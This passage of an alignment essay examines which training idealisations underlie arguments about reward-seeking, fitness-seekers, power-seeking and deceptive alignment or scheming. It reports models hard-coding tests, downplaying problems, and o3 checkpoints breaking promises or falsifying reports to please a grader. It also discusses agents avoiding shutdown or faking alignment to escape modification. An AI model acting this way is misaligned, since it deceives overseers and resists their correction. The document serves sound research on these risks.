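Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments on Turner's essay that reward and the intended task don't always occur together, because designers would need extraordinary care to make them match perfectly. He argued that if a system understands the world well, a policy that chooses the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform one that tries to complete the task. He therefore usually expects gradient descent to select the reward-seeking policy over time.

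Christiano was comparing two policies on the training that developers actually carry out. He wasn't relying on a global optimum, since he agreed that gradient descent won't generally find optimal policies.

An invented example shows what the comparison requires. Suppose a model trains on programming tasks, and a fraction q of them have a faulty test that rejects correct code. On those tasks, a task-directed policy writes correct code and earns 0, while a reward-directed policy writes whatever passes and earns 1. On all other tasks both earn 1. If the model follows the reward-directed policy with probability p, and each policy has its own logit, the exact gradient gives

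dp/dt = 2q p²(1 − p)²

Starting from p = 1%, the time until the model follows the reward-directed policy half the time is:

| Share of faulty tests, q | Time to p = 1/2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | Never |
| 0.1% | 54,000 |
| 2% | 2,700 |
| 10% | 540 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, 2,700 time units is 27,000 updates. Unlimited training therefore makes no difference if q is zero, and a finite run is enough if q is above zero. Christiano's argument requires that reward and task diverge in some episodes the model actually experiences, that p start above zero, and that reasoning about reward only slightly reduce the policy's reward on ordinary tasks. At q = 2%, the reward-directed policy loses its lead if that reduction exceeds about 0.02 per ordinary task.

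Turner doubted that p would start above zero. He wrote that an agent early in training has no more reason to think about reward than about the colour of the walls. But he also wrote that he hadn't analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model's pretraining text includes discussions of reward, so it may already produce some thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner has since accepted this and thinks reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, although he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

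Even if all its premises hold, Christiano's argument doesn't establish that training will produce a reward-directed policy. The model could keep its task-directed habits and add one rule for faulty tests, such as writing in the expected answer. It would get exactly as much reward as the reward-directed policy. The argument gives a good reason to expect training to gradually remove purely task-directed behaviour, but leaves open what will replace it.

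### Agents that avoid the revealing cases

An agent's own choices can keep q at zero. Turner gave the example of an agent that has always earned a reward of 1 for getting raspberries and now faces a maze with a blueberry worth a reward of 100. If it foresees that getting the blueberry would turn it into an agent that seeks blueberries, it may stay out of the maze. It then never receives the update that would have changed it, however long training lasts.

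Another commenter, Jacob Cannell, objected that an agent able to predict the update could also predict the reward, and that any sensible agent would then take the blueberry. This assumes that the agent chooses by predicted reward, which is the point in dispute. An agent that chooses by values it learned earlier could predict the reward of 100 and still prefer raspberries.

Steve Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, developed the same idea. Suppose reward coincides with task completion in the first examples an agent sees. The agent may come to want task completion, reward, or both, and Byrnes thinks it is hard to predict which. If it mostly wants task completion, and is by then smart, self-aware and in control of its situation, it may deliberately avoid cases where the two don't coincide, as people avoid addictive drugs that would change what they want. Byrnes would therefore weaken Turner's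 claim to say only that such an agent might not end up pursuing reward.

Whether avoidance protects the agent's goal depends on how the algorithm assigns credit. A reader pointed out that Hubinger and colleagues' work on learned optimisation seems to imply the opposite behaviour: the raspberry-lover takes the blueberry so that training won't change its goal. Byrnes answered that their account mostly concerns updates at the end of an episode, whereas he was thinking of an agent that plans with a model and learns continually. With updates at the end of an episode, a high score can preserve the whole policy that earned it, but in the agent Byrnes had in mind, getting blueberries strengthens the desire for blueberries in particular.

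Lukas Finnveden accepted that Byrnes's story is plausible if reward and task almost always agree and separate only in extreme cases, such as an AI seizing control of its reward, but found it less plausible if they differ slightly all the time. When people rate a model's answers, for example, the model can almost always score slightly higher by working out which answer they will rate highest.

In the programming example, a gain of 1 on 2% of tasks and a gain of 0.02 on every task give the reward-directed policy the same average lead, so the exact gradient takes 2,700 time units in both cases. But an agent could avoid a rare type of task and still do the others, whereas it could avoid a gain available on every task only by refusing to work. Language models also have less control over their training than Byrnes's agent. A model can decline to try an exploit, but developers usually choose the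 tasks, so it can't prevent some of them from having faulty tests.

Byrnes replied to Finnveden that other influences, such as regularisation, could still favour a policy that gets slightly less reward. This can happen in a finite run or when a penalty is permanent. The penalty would have to outweigh the lost reward, which becomes harder as the policy's deviations from maximising reward get larger or more frequent.

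### The behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), by Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offers a framework for working out what might replace task-directed behaviour. It treats an AI's decisions as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations inside the system that affect its actions. Training selects a pattern if the pattern's influence grows. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some outcome, which can be as modest as closing every bracket in a piece of code.

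To predict which patterns will last, Mallen draws a causal graph of what an AI's actions lead to. For a coding agent whose reward adds up its passed tests and a score from a reward model, the main line of the graph is roughly:

actions → passed tests and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power → distant goals

"Influence in deployment" means that the pattern still affects behaviour when people use the finished system. A pattern's fitness is the degree to which the actions it produces cause this influence. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log files where developers record rewards. This motivation is as fit as wanting reward if the agent can raise the number only by passing tests, but it gains no fitness if the agent can edit the logs without changing the reward used for training. The fitness of some motivations therefore depends on what the agent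 can do.

Three kinds of motivation have the highest possible fitness in this graph:

- **Fitness-seekers** want influence in deployment itself, or something close to it that causes it, such as reward.
- **Schemers** want something that influence in deployment would help them achieve, such as a world full of paperclips, so they pursue reward as a means.
- **Optimal kludges** combine narrower motivations, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, in proportions that together earn the most reward.

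The motivation developers intended is usually not among them, because some faulty tests reward disobedience. Developers can improve its chances by correcting the reward or by changing the instructions to ask for the rewarded behaviour.

Requiring perfect fitness doesn't favor any of the three kinds of motivation, because all three choose the same actions in training. Mallen compares selection with Bayesian inference. Suppose the three start with weights in the ratio 1 to 4 to 5. If they always earn the same reward, Bayesian updating never changes that ratio, however many episodes there are. Under policy gradients, the most common motivation could grow relative to the others, as in Geodesic's model, but this would be because it started with the largest share, not because it had higher fitness.

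Other influences have to break the tie. Mallen calls them implicit priors, and they favour different kinds of model. Simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers, since each has one goal that covers every situation. The number of possible goals may favour schemers, since there are vastly more long-term goals than ways of seeking fitness. Speed may favour a kludge, whose habits need little reasoning. A schemer also needs reasoning about when to stop pursuing reward, and if training never exercises that reasoning, the model may lose it and become a reward-seeker. More selection would eventually outweigh some priors, such as habits from pretraining, but it wouldn't remove the pressure against unused reasoning.

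Variety in training also works against kludges. When a model has no habit for a new kind of task but can work out what will be rewarded, the update strengthens its general motivations. *Physics of RL* expresses this effect in equations. Mallen thinks it highly plausible, though, that training won't be varied enough to eliminate kludges. If developers use only a few kinds of reward function, one narrow motivation for each may be enough.

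### Fitness-seekers that want different things

Reward-seekers are only one type of fitness-seeker. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), Mallen describes three idealised types:

- A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants the highest reward in the current episode.
- A return-on-the-action seeker wants the highest return following its current action, because that is what reinforces the action.
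- A deployment-influence seeker wants to be the pattern that does the work in deployment, even if it has to give up reward.

If training gives a single undiscounted reward at the end of each episode, as is standard for language models, every action's return equals the episode's reward. The first two types then act identically in training, however long it lasts. They can act differently if the algorithm treats actions within an episode differently. For instance, PPO limits how far one round of training can change an action's probability, usually to about 20%, and beyond that limit extra return brings no extra reinforcement.

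Developers might distinguish a reward-on-the-episode seeker from a deployment-influence seeker with what Redwood Research calls an honest test. They truthfully offer the AI complete control over its weights and training in an isolated container, then see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An AI that cares only about current reward should accept, even if it knows the developers will respond by not deploying it, while one that wants influence in deployment should decline. The test works only if the AI believes the offer, and a suspicious AI might expect the developers to interrupt it before it collected any reward.

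If developers keep retraining every model that accepts the offer, they may end up with one that has learned to distrust it, or one that seeks influence instead of reward. The selection argument therefore doesn't support a prediction as narrow as "it will seek reward", even assuming that training produces some kind of fitness-seeker. Mallen also expects real models to have a mixture of these motivations and other goals.

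### Why training may stop short of maximal fitness

Mallen doesn't expect dangerously capable AIs to behave with maximal fitness, because developers won't optimise their behaviour arbitrarily hard. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning some reward hacks that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them. Their behaviour stays closer to that of the pretrained model.

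In the Bayesian comparison, one should expect a draw from the final probabilities, which may not favor the hypothesis that gained the most. Suppose the intended motivation starts at 99% and reward-seeking at 1%, and selection multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by 20. Reward-seeking gains the most but ends at only about 17%. If selection continued without end and reward-seeking always did better, its probability would approach 100%. The argument from maximal fitness needs that limit, or at least enough selection to overcome the starting odds.

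Even endless training might not provide enough selection if early events prevent later ones. An AI that developers catch and penalise for a reward hack a few times may never try it again, and so never discover a subtler version that would succeed. Mallen finds this kind of path dependence somewhat plausible, and says that if it is common, his model wouldn't help much to predict motivations.

Developers also select models in ways that the reward doesn't capture. They run evaluations, inspect the model's reasoning and decide whether to deploy it. A strict reward-seeker that fails an honest test loses its influence in deployment, so it no longer has maximal fitness once the graph includes these decisions. An AI may also misjudge its situation. If a schemer mistakes a test for a real opportunity to attack, it could be replaced by an AI with a cruder motivation that never looks for such opportunities.

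These qualifications fit Mallen's description of current systems. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) reports that models routinely hard-code test cases, train on test sets and downplay problems. It finds that this misbehaviour increasingly resembles fitness-seeking but is still somewhat incoherent.

### Measuring reward-seeking with false beliefs

A model that tries to do what its developers want and a model that tries to satisfy its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) distinguished them by giving models false beliefs under which the grader rewards the opposite of what the developers want. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's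 behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

Stating such a belief in the prompt works badly because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. The researchers instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts, written as if the belief were true. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed an AI acting on the belief, so the models couldn't copy the behaviour from them.

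One copy of a model might learn that the grader rewards single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership wants double ones. A second copy learns the reverse. If R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which the two copies use single quotation marks, the measure is

gap = log[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − log[R₂/(1 − R₂)]

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The logarithms keep the measure sensitive when a rate is close to 0 or 1.

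The documents need to describe a conflict between the two parties. In early trials, they described only one party's preference, and models assumed that the others shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must endorse the law.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other evaluations, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to training that was too weak to overcome the original model's existing preference for the grader.

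They then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The tests set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law on three matters of coding style. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour rose from the early to the late checkpoint in all three comparisons. The gaps in comparisons without the grader changed little. The rise in the grader's favour was clear on two of the four main evaluations, but the results were mixed on the other two.

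The largest effect came in a test of honesty, where a model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, then could finish its task only by using it:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The gap on the logarithmic scale was about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. A second test, in which a model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

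The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests. They set the grader against each of the other parties in turn. The average difference in how often the models used the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so a habit of editing them can't easily explain the change.

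### What the measurement bears on

This evidence favours Christiano's expectation that ordinary training can make a model more attentive to what earns reward. The change appeared between checkpoints of one finite run, so it didn't depend on any limit. The researchers didn't vary how often reward diverged from the task, so we can't tell whether this divergence caused the change. It's also unclear how general the effect is, because the trend comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. Fine-tuning might also have changed the models in unintended ways.

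The promise experiment doesn't directly test Turner's claim about reward optimisers, because the models that broke the promise still completed a task. One transcript comes closer to testing it. A user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggested that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model gave an even one. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show the reliable preference that Turner's definition requires.

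Of Mallen's three kinds, the results are evidence against a kludge made only of fixed habits, because the models adapted to new beliefs about the grader. A kludge could still include a general habit of pleasing graders in coding tasks. The measurement also can't distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from a schemer that pursues it as a means, because both adapt in this way.

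| Claim | Limit it needs | Does a weaker premise suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Training forces an agent to pursue even a distant, untried reward | Endless exploration, or value iteration run to convergence | Yes, if the agent plans by predicted reward and its model already includes that reward |
| Selection for reward doesn't by itself produce an agent that wants reward (Turner) | None | It is enough that something else always accompanies reward in training |
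| Reward-directed policies displace purely task-directed ones (Christiano) | None | Yes: reward and task separate in some training episodes, the model sometimes acts for reward, and the gain exceeds the cost |
| An agent can keep a goal other than reward by avoiding revealing cases (Byrnes) | None | It is enough that the agent can foresee those cases and avoid them |
| Avoidance fails when small deviations are everywhere (Finnveden) | None | Yes, if no other influence outweighs the gain |
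| The trained AI's motivation is maximally fit | Selection that reaches the global optimum | Only if selection is strong enough to overcome the priors and early training doesn't close off the fittest behaviour |
| The trained AI is a reward-seeker, and not a schemer or a kludge | No limit settles it if all three are equally fit | It needs a separate argument from simplicity, speed, variety or the starting model |
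| Reinforcement learning made o3 checkpoints more responsive to the grader | None | The measurement supports it directly for one run |

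## Which limits the arguments about power-seeking and deceptive alignment need

An agent can usually do more to achieve its goals, whatever they are, if it stays switched on and keeps its options open. This observation is the starting point for some well-known arguments that trained agents will resist shutdown, or will behave well in training only so that they can do something else later. These arguments rely on different idealisations of training.

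### Most reward functions favour staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In a simplified version of their example, an agent stands at a fork. Going left shuts it down for good. Going right leads through a corridor to two connected rooms, and the agent can stay in either one forever. Suppose it maximises its average reward over the long run, so the corridor doesn't matter, and the three final states give 10, 5 and 0 per step in some order:

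| Shut down | Room A | Room B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. "Most reward functions favour staying on" means that in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements favour staying on as favour shutting down. Here, four favour staying on and two favour shutting down.

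They define the power of a state s as an average over reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the best possible return from s under R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't control, and the factor in front converts the total into a reward per step. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a shut-down agent has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent in either room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

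This argument takes two limits, an optimal policy and a discount factor γ that goes to 1. An agent with γ = 0 would compare only the rewards of the shutdown state and the corridor, and random rewards would favour each equally often. Turner and colleagues also prove a theorem that holds for every γ, but it requires one branch of the fork to contain an exact copy of the other. Both theorems count reward functions regardless of how likely developers are to choose them, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually try to specify good ones.

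### Retargetable agents

An agent that has never found the two rooms can't head for them, however much reward they offer. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore uses a weaker property than optimality that still produces the tendency to seek power. The paper considers any procedure that takes parameters, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is n-retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if n different swaps can each turn any parameters that favour A into parameters that favour B, without ever producing the same parameters twice. In every orbit, at least n times as many rearrangements then favour B as favour A.

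In the graph, n is 2, because swapping the reward for shutdown with that of either room turns the two rows that favour shutdown into the four that favour staying on. The result doesn't require an optimal agent. If an agent reaches the best final state 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, shutdown is still more likely than staying on in only two of the six rows. Even an agent that picks a final state at random would stay on two-thirds of the time, so a tendency to stay on is not by itself evidence that an agent wants power.

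The condition can fail when an agent explores poorly. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, DQN, an early version of Q-learning with a neural network, doesn't learn to leave the first room, so rearranging the rewards for items can't make it go elsewhere. A better algorithm might also explore three neighbouring rooms and find a sword. If it stays in the first room because the key there gives more reward than the sword, swapping the two rewards makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because developers want to use them for many tasks. The argument therefore requires enough exploration for an agent to discover its options, which is much less than endless exploration.

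They also conjecture that, under mild conditions, a procedure that develops this tendency in the limit of unlimited running time will show it after some finite time. Those conditions would have to restrict the size of the rewards. Suppose value iteration starts from a table that greatly overrates shutdown. With γ = 0.99, the error halves about every 69 rounds, so if all the rewards were half as large, they would take about 69 more rounds to outweigh the error. The rewards can be halved indefinitely, so no single finite time would be long enough for every reward function.

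### Goals that training leaves open

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) apply the theorem to one trained agent. They assume training gives the agent a goal, represented as a reward function that may differ from the one developers used. Their "training-compatible goal set" contains every goal for which the agent's actions in training were optimal. For the CoinRun agent, it includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. Rearranging the rewards of states the agent never visited in training always gives another goal in the set.

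The agent then faces a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. From there, it can't return to any state it visited in training. Let n be the number of states that it can reach and keep returning to. If the discount factor is high enough, at least n goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown for every one that leads it to accept. The agent therefore avoids shutdown under at least two-thirds of the goals when n is 2, and at least 99% when n is 99.

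Shutdown gives its reward only once in this set-up, so a state counts towards n if the agent's discounted visits to it total more than one. If the agent can stay in a room but reaches it 10 steps later than it would have reached shutdown, the room counts when γ is above about 0.84. For a 100-step delay, γ must be above about 0.97.

More training on the same distribution wouldn't change these fractions, because they depend on states that the distribution leaves out. Training that covered shutdown and the states beyond it could change them. The proof also assumes that the agent pursues its goal optimally in the new situation and that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the set.

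The random choice of goal is the weakest premise. Suppose nine goals lead an agent to avoid shutdown for each one that leads it to accept shutdown, but training is 20 times as likely to produce any given goal of the second kind. The agent would then accept shutdown about 69% of the time. Krakovna and Kramar list this premise among those they want future work to relax. Researchers could replace it with measurements of the goals that a training method produces, such as those Brown and Young made by offering maze agents pairs of objects.

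Another limitation is that in many situations an agent's options can't be ranked by power, so a general tendency to seek power doesn't help predict its choice (*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, 2025). The paper argues that the tendency is more predictive if agents have opportunities to gain absolute or near-absolute power.

### Why a network might learn to search

The theorem about trained agents assumes training produces a goal. Hubinger and colleagues asked when training would produce a mesa-optimizer, a model that searches for ways to meet its own objective.

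One reason Hubinger and colleagues give for expecting search is compression, which no longer applies if capacity is unlimited and the network can store every answer. A bias towards short programs could have the same effect as limited capacity. Suppose a route through a long maze has 1,000 junctions with three exits each. Storing the route takes about 1,585 bits, while a general program for finding routes might take 500. The bias might then favour search even if training contained only this one maze. But training could also penalise computing time, which they expect to favour stored answers over search.

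Their other main reason is variety, which they illustrate with a toy model. Training supplies P bits of optimisation, roughly in proportion to the number of steps. It can spend f(x) of them on building a network that does x bits of search in whatever situation it meets. The rest goes into habits for N situations, each of which needs a different habit. The total optimisation for each situation is

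(P − f(x))/N + x

If f(x) = 10x², for example, the best x is N/20, as long as training can afford it:

| Training, P | Situations, N | Bits from search | Bits from habits, per situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 1 | 49.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 1 | about 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 10 | 4,995 |

Longer training on the same situations improves the habits but doesn't change the amount of search. With these numbers, search contributes more than habits only if N is above about 3.7 times the square root of P. So unlimited steps support the prediction of a learned optimiser only if the variety of situations grows fast enough with them.

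### When deception pays

A model that searches might search for exactly what its developers want. Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model has some other goal and performs well in training so that training won't change it. They propose that this requires three things:

- The model's goal extends beyond the next update to its parameters.
- The model knows that training is selecting for some objective, and has some idea what the objective is.
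- It expects the threat of modification to end.

In their example, an agent wants to reach corner B of a small grid as often as possible, while training rewards corner A. There are five episodes, and training can change the agent only after each of the first two. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training changes its goal and it reaches B only that one time. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the other three.

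The incentive depends on how long the agent has to wait. Suppose it discounts each later episode by a factor δ and expects k training episodes followed by an endless deployment. Waiting is worth δ^k/(1 − δ), while going to B at once is worth 1. The agent would wait through at most 458 training episodes if δ = 0.99, and at most 21 if δ = 0.9. If it expects training to last forever, waiting is worth nothing.

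Literally endless training removes the incentive to deceive, provided the model knows training won't end. Hubinger and colleagues reply that the incentive depends on what the model expects. A model might wrongly expect training to end, or see a way to stop the updates itself.

This step needs a model that understands its training and cares about what happens after the current episode, but it doesn't depend on scarce capacity. Hubinger and colleagues think such long-range goals are most likely to develop if the training tasks require them, for example because actions in one episode permanently affect later ones.

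### Does training forget its history?

Hubinger returned to the question in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, which assumes "the limit of adversarial training". Developers keep adding situations where an imperfect goal leads to mistakes, such as levels with the coin in a new place, until the model has to understand exactly what they want. Three kinds of model then perform perfectly:

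- An internally aligned model has the developers' objective built in as its own goal.
- A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what they want and doing it.
- A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal and plays along.

Because these models behave identically in training, which one training produces depends on its inductive biases. Hubinger considers two possibilities, which differ on whether the effects of earlier training eventually disappear. Under high path-dependence, runs of the same training process can end in very different models, depending on what each model learned along the way. Under low path-dependence, all runs converge on essentially the same simple solution.

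If the path of training affects the final model, Hubinger asks which kind of model is easiest to reach from one with rough goals, or "proxies", such as going to the right-hand side of the screen. To become internally aligned, the model has to perfect these proxies before it learns how its training works. He thinks this is unlikely, because improving the proxies brings diminishing returns, while learning more about the world keeps improving performance. To become corrigibly aligned, the model needs a precise pointer to what developers want. He compares an imprecise pointer to a duckling's habit of following the first thing it sees, which fails when that thing isn't its mother. To become deceptive, the model only has to turn its rough goals into long-term ones. It then uses everything it knows about training to perform well, so further training puts little pressure on its goals to change.

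This story depends on events early in training, long before the adversarial limit. The model has to learn about its training while its proxies are still poor, and small changes must be enough to make those proxies long-term. Hubinger acknowledges that a simple training objective, such as predicting text, might let a model perfect its goal before it learns about its training.

For the case where the result of training doesn't depend on the path it took, Hubinger compares the models' simplicity and speed. Suppose the full objective takes 1,000 bits to specify, the corrigible model's pointer to it takes 200, and the simplest long-term goal for a deceptive model takes 30. If each extra bit halves a model's probability, the deceptive model is by far the most probable. But it also has to identify the training objective in order to behave as though it were aligned. If that takes the same 200-bit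 pointer, its total is 230 bits, and the corrigible model becomes about a billion times as probable. Hubinger answers that the deceptive model works out the objective as it runs, using knowledge that all three models need anyway. The argument from simplicity therefore depends on how much of the pointer that general knowledge already supplies.

A bias towards speed disfavours deception, because a deceptive model has to spend time reasoning from its own goal to the training objective. Hubinger doubts that developers can rely on this. On a translation task, the smallest networks that fitted the training data had about the worst error on new data, and he concludes that models trained with a strong bias towards speed generalise badly. This is weak evidence, because early stopping can remove that peak in the error.

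Hubinger's evidence for high path-dependence includes copies of a language model that generalised differently after fine-tuning on the same data. He cites grokking as evidence for low path-dependence, along with research in which gradient descent found solutions with roughly the same probabilities as random sampling from the starting distribution. In 2022 he leaned slightly towards low path-dependence.

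Even linear models can behave either way. The two-weight maze model's weights depended on their starting values however long it trained, while the maximum-margin classifier eventually lost that dependence.

More recent experiments have also had mixed results. In 2026, some of Gibson and colleagues' networks switched from a general method to memorising, while Brown and Young's maze agents could end up with different preferences depending on which of two goals they learned first.

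These results make sense if the effects of earlier training fade only where training still favours one solution over another. Memorising gave a lower training loss than the general method, but the maze agents' preferences between objects never affected their reward. Wurgaft and colleagues' 2025 account fits this too, since it allows the switch between two solutions to be delayed indefinitely when their outputs are nearly the same.

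Hubinger's three models are assumed to be tied, so we can't learn much about them from evidence of forgetting in cases without a tie. Low path-dependence would need some other pressure, such as weight decay, that separates the three models and acts for long enough. These experiments used small networks that couldn't reason about their own training, so they can't show which of the three models such a pressure would favour.

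### Counting the models that remain

*Scheming AIs* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, discusses another way to choose between tied models. Carlsmith defines schemers as AIs that perform well in training in order to gain power later, for themselves or other AIs. If performing well is a good way to gain power, a very wide range of goals could motivate scheming, whereas an AI that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward. According to the strict counting argument, training will therefore probably select a schemer, other things being equal, because there are "more" schemers that do well. Carlsmith finds a weaker, "hazy" version more convincing. In this version, there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a reason training would avoid it.

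Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* answers with a parody. A network can do almost anything on new data and still fit its training examples, so far more of the functions that fit them fail to generalise than succeed. In one experiment, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 19,999 possible sums, so a function picked at random from all those that fit the 992 answers would get a new problem right about once in 20,000 tries, but real networks do far better. Training can reach the bad solutions too. Researchers who deliberately rewarded failure on held-out data found networks that fitted the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones.

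Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility. Its results depend on how one divides the possibilities. Treating "schemer" and "not a schemer" as two equal possibilities gives a 50% chance of a schemer, while listing every goal separately may give nearly 100%. They also doubt that a network stores its goal in a separate component that could hold any goal. In their view, talk of goals summarises patterns in behaviour, so there may be no list of goals for training to draw from.

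In the comments on the essay, Hubinger and others replied that the parody counts the wrong things, and that one should count programs or parameter settings because more of them compute a simple function than a complex one. Suppose every program is 20 bits long. A function that needs only 8 bits leaves 12 free, so 4,096 programs compute it, while only 32 programs compute a function that needs 15 bits. This count favours simple functions and is consistent with the fact that networks generalise.

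A commenter then asked why the number of goals still matters if simplicity sets the weights. Another answered that one multiplies the number of possibilities by their relative probability. Suppose there is one aligned goal with weight 2⁻²⁰ and 1,024 scheming goals. If each scheming goal has weight 2⁻²⁵, schemers are 32 times as probable as the aligned model. If each has weight 2⁻³⁵, the aligned model is 32 times as probable as the schemers. The number of goals is the same in both cases, so the weights determine which outcome is more probable.

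Another objection to the counting argument came from the CoinRun results. Moving the coin in a small share of levels largely corrected the agents' behaviour, even though countless strange policies would also have fitted those levels. A defender of the argument replied that those agents couldn't scheme, and that more varied data can eliminate an agent that simply runs to the right but not a capable schemer that recognises each new test and passes it. This reply assumes that such schemers are already among the candidates and that they never make a mistake.

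With endless training, counting also matters only if the models earn exactly the same reward. Suppose schemers start out 1,000 times as probable as aligned models, but their extra reasoning slightly lowers their reward, so that each episode cuts their relative odds by 0.1%. After about 6,900 episodes the aligned models are more probable, and the schemers' share approaches zero as training continues. If the rewards were exactly equal, as with Mallen's three kinds of motivation, the odds would stay the same. Counting can also decide the result of a finite run, which may end before the difference in reward outweighs the schemers' initial advantage.

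*counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) states the missing premise in its general form of the argument, which applies "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer outcome. Belrose and Pope think such reasons exist. For example, they argue that networks favour functions that change little when their inputs change slightly, while a schemer must switch its behaviour suddenly in response to subtle cues. They put the probability that future AIs will spontaneously become schemers at perhaps 0.1% or less.

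The addition example is a strong objection to treating all functions as equally likely, but it doesn't support a figure that low. Without the principle of indifference, an estimate still requires a measure over models that can scheme, and nobody has one for a realistic network.

| Argument | Limit it needs | Weaker substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown | The global optimum, with a discount factor at or near 1 | A retargetable training method that explores enough to find the agent's options |
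| Trained agents avoid shutdown in new situations | No limit on training, but optimal pursuit of the learned goal | Measurements of which goals training produces, and an agent competent enough to act on them |
| Compression favours a learned optimiser | Capacity that stays scarce as tasks multiply | A strong enough bias towards short programs |
| Variety favours a learned optimiser | Variety that grows fast enough relative to training steps | Enough variety that search does better than separate habits |
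| A model with another goal has reason to deceive | None, and training that the model knows to be endless removes the reason | A model that understands its training, cares about later episodes and expects the updates to stop |
| Deception is the easiest model to reach | Adversarial training that exposes every imperfect goal | A model that learns about its training before its goals are accurate, and training that doesn't later undo the result |
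| Deception is the simplest solution | The same adversarial limit, and enough steps to forget the starting point | A measured bias that favours deceptive models despite their slower reasoning |
| Schemers outnumber other models | An exact tie in training, and a measure over the tied models | A near-tie that lasts for the length of the run, with the same kind of measure |
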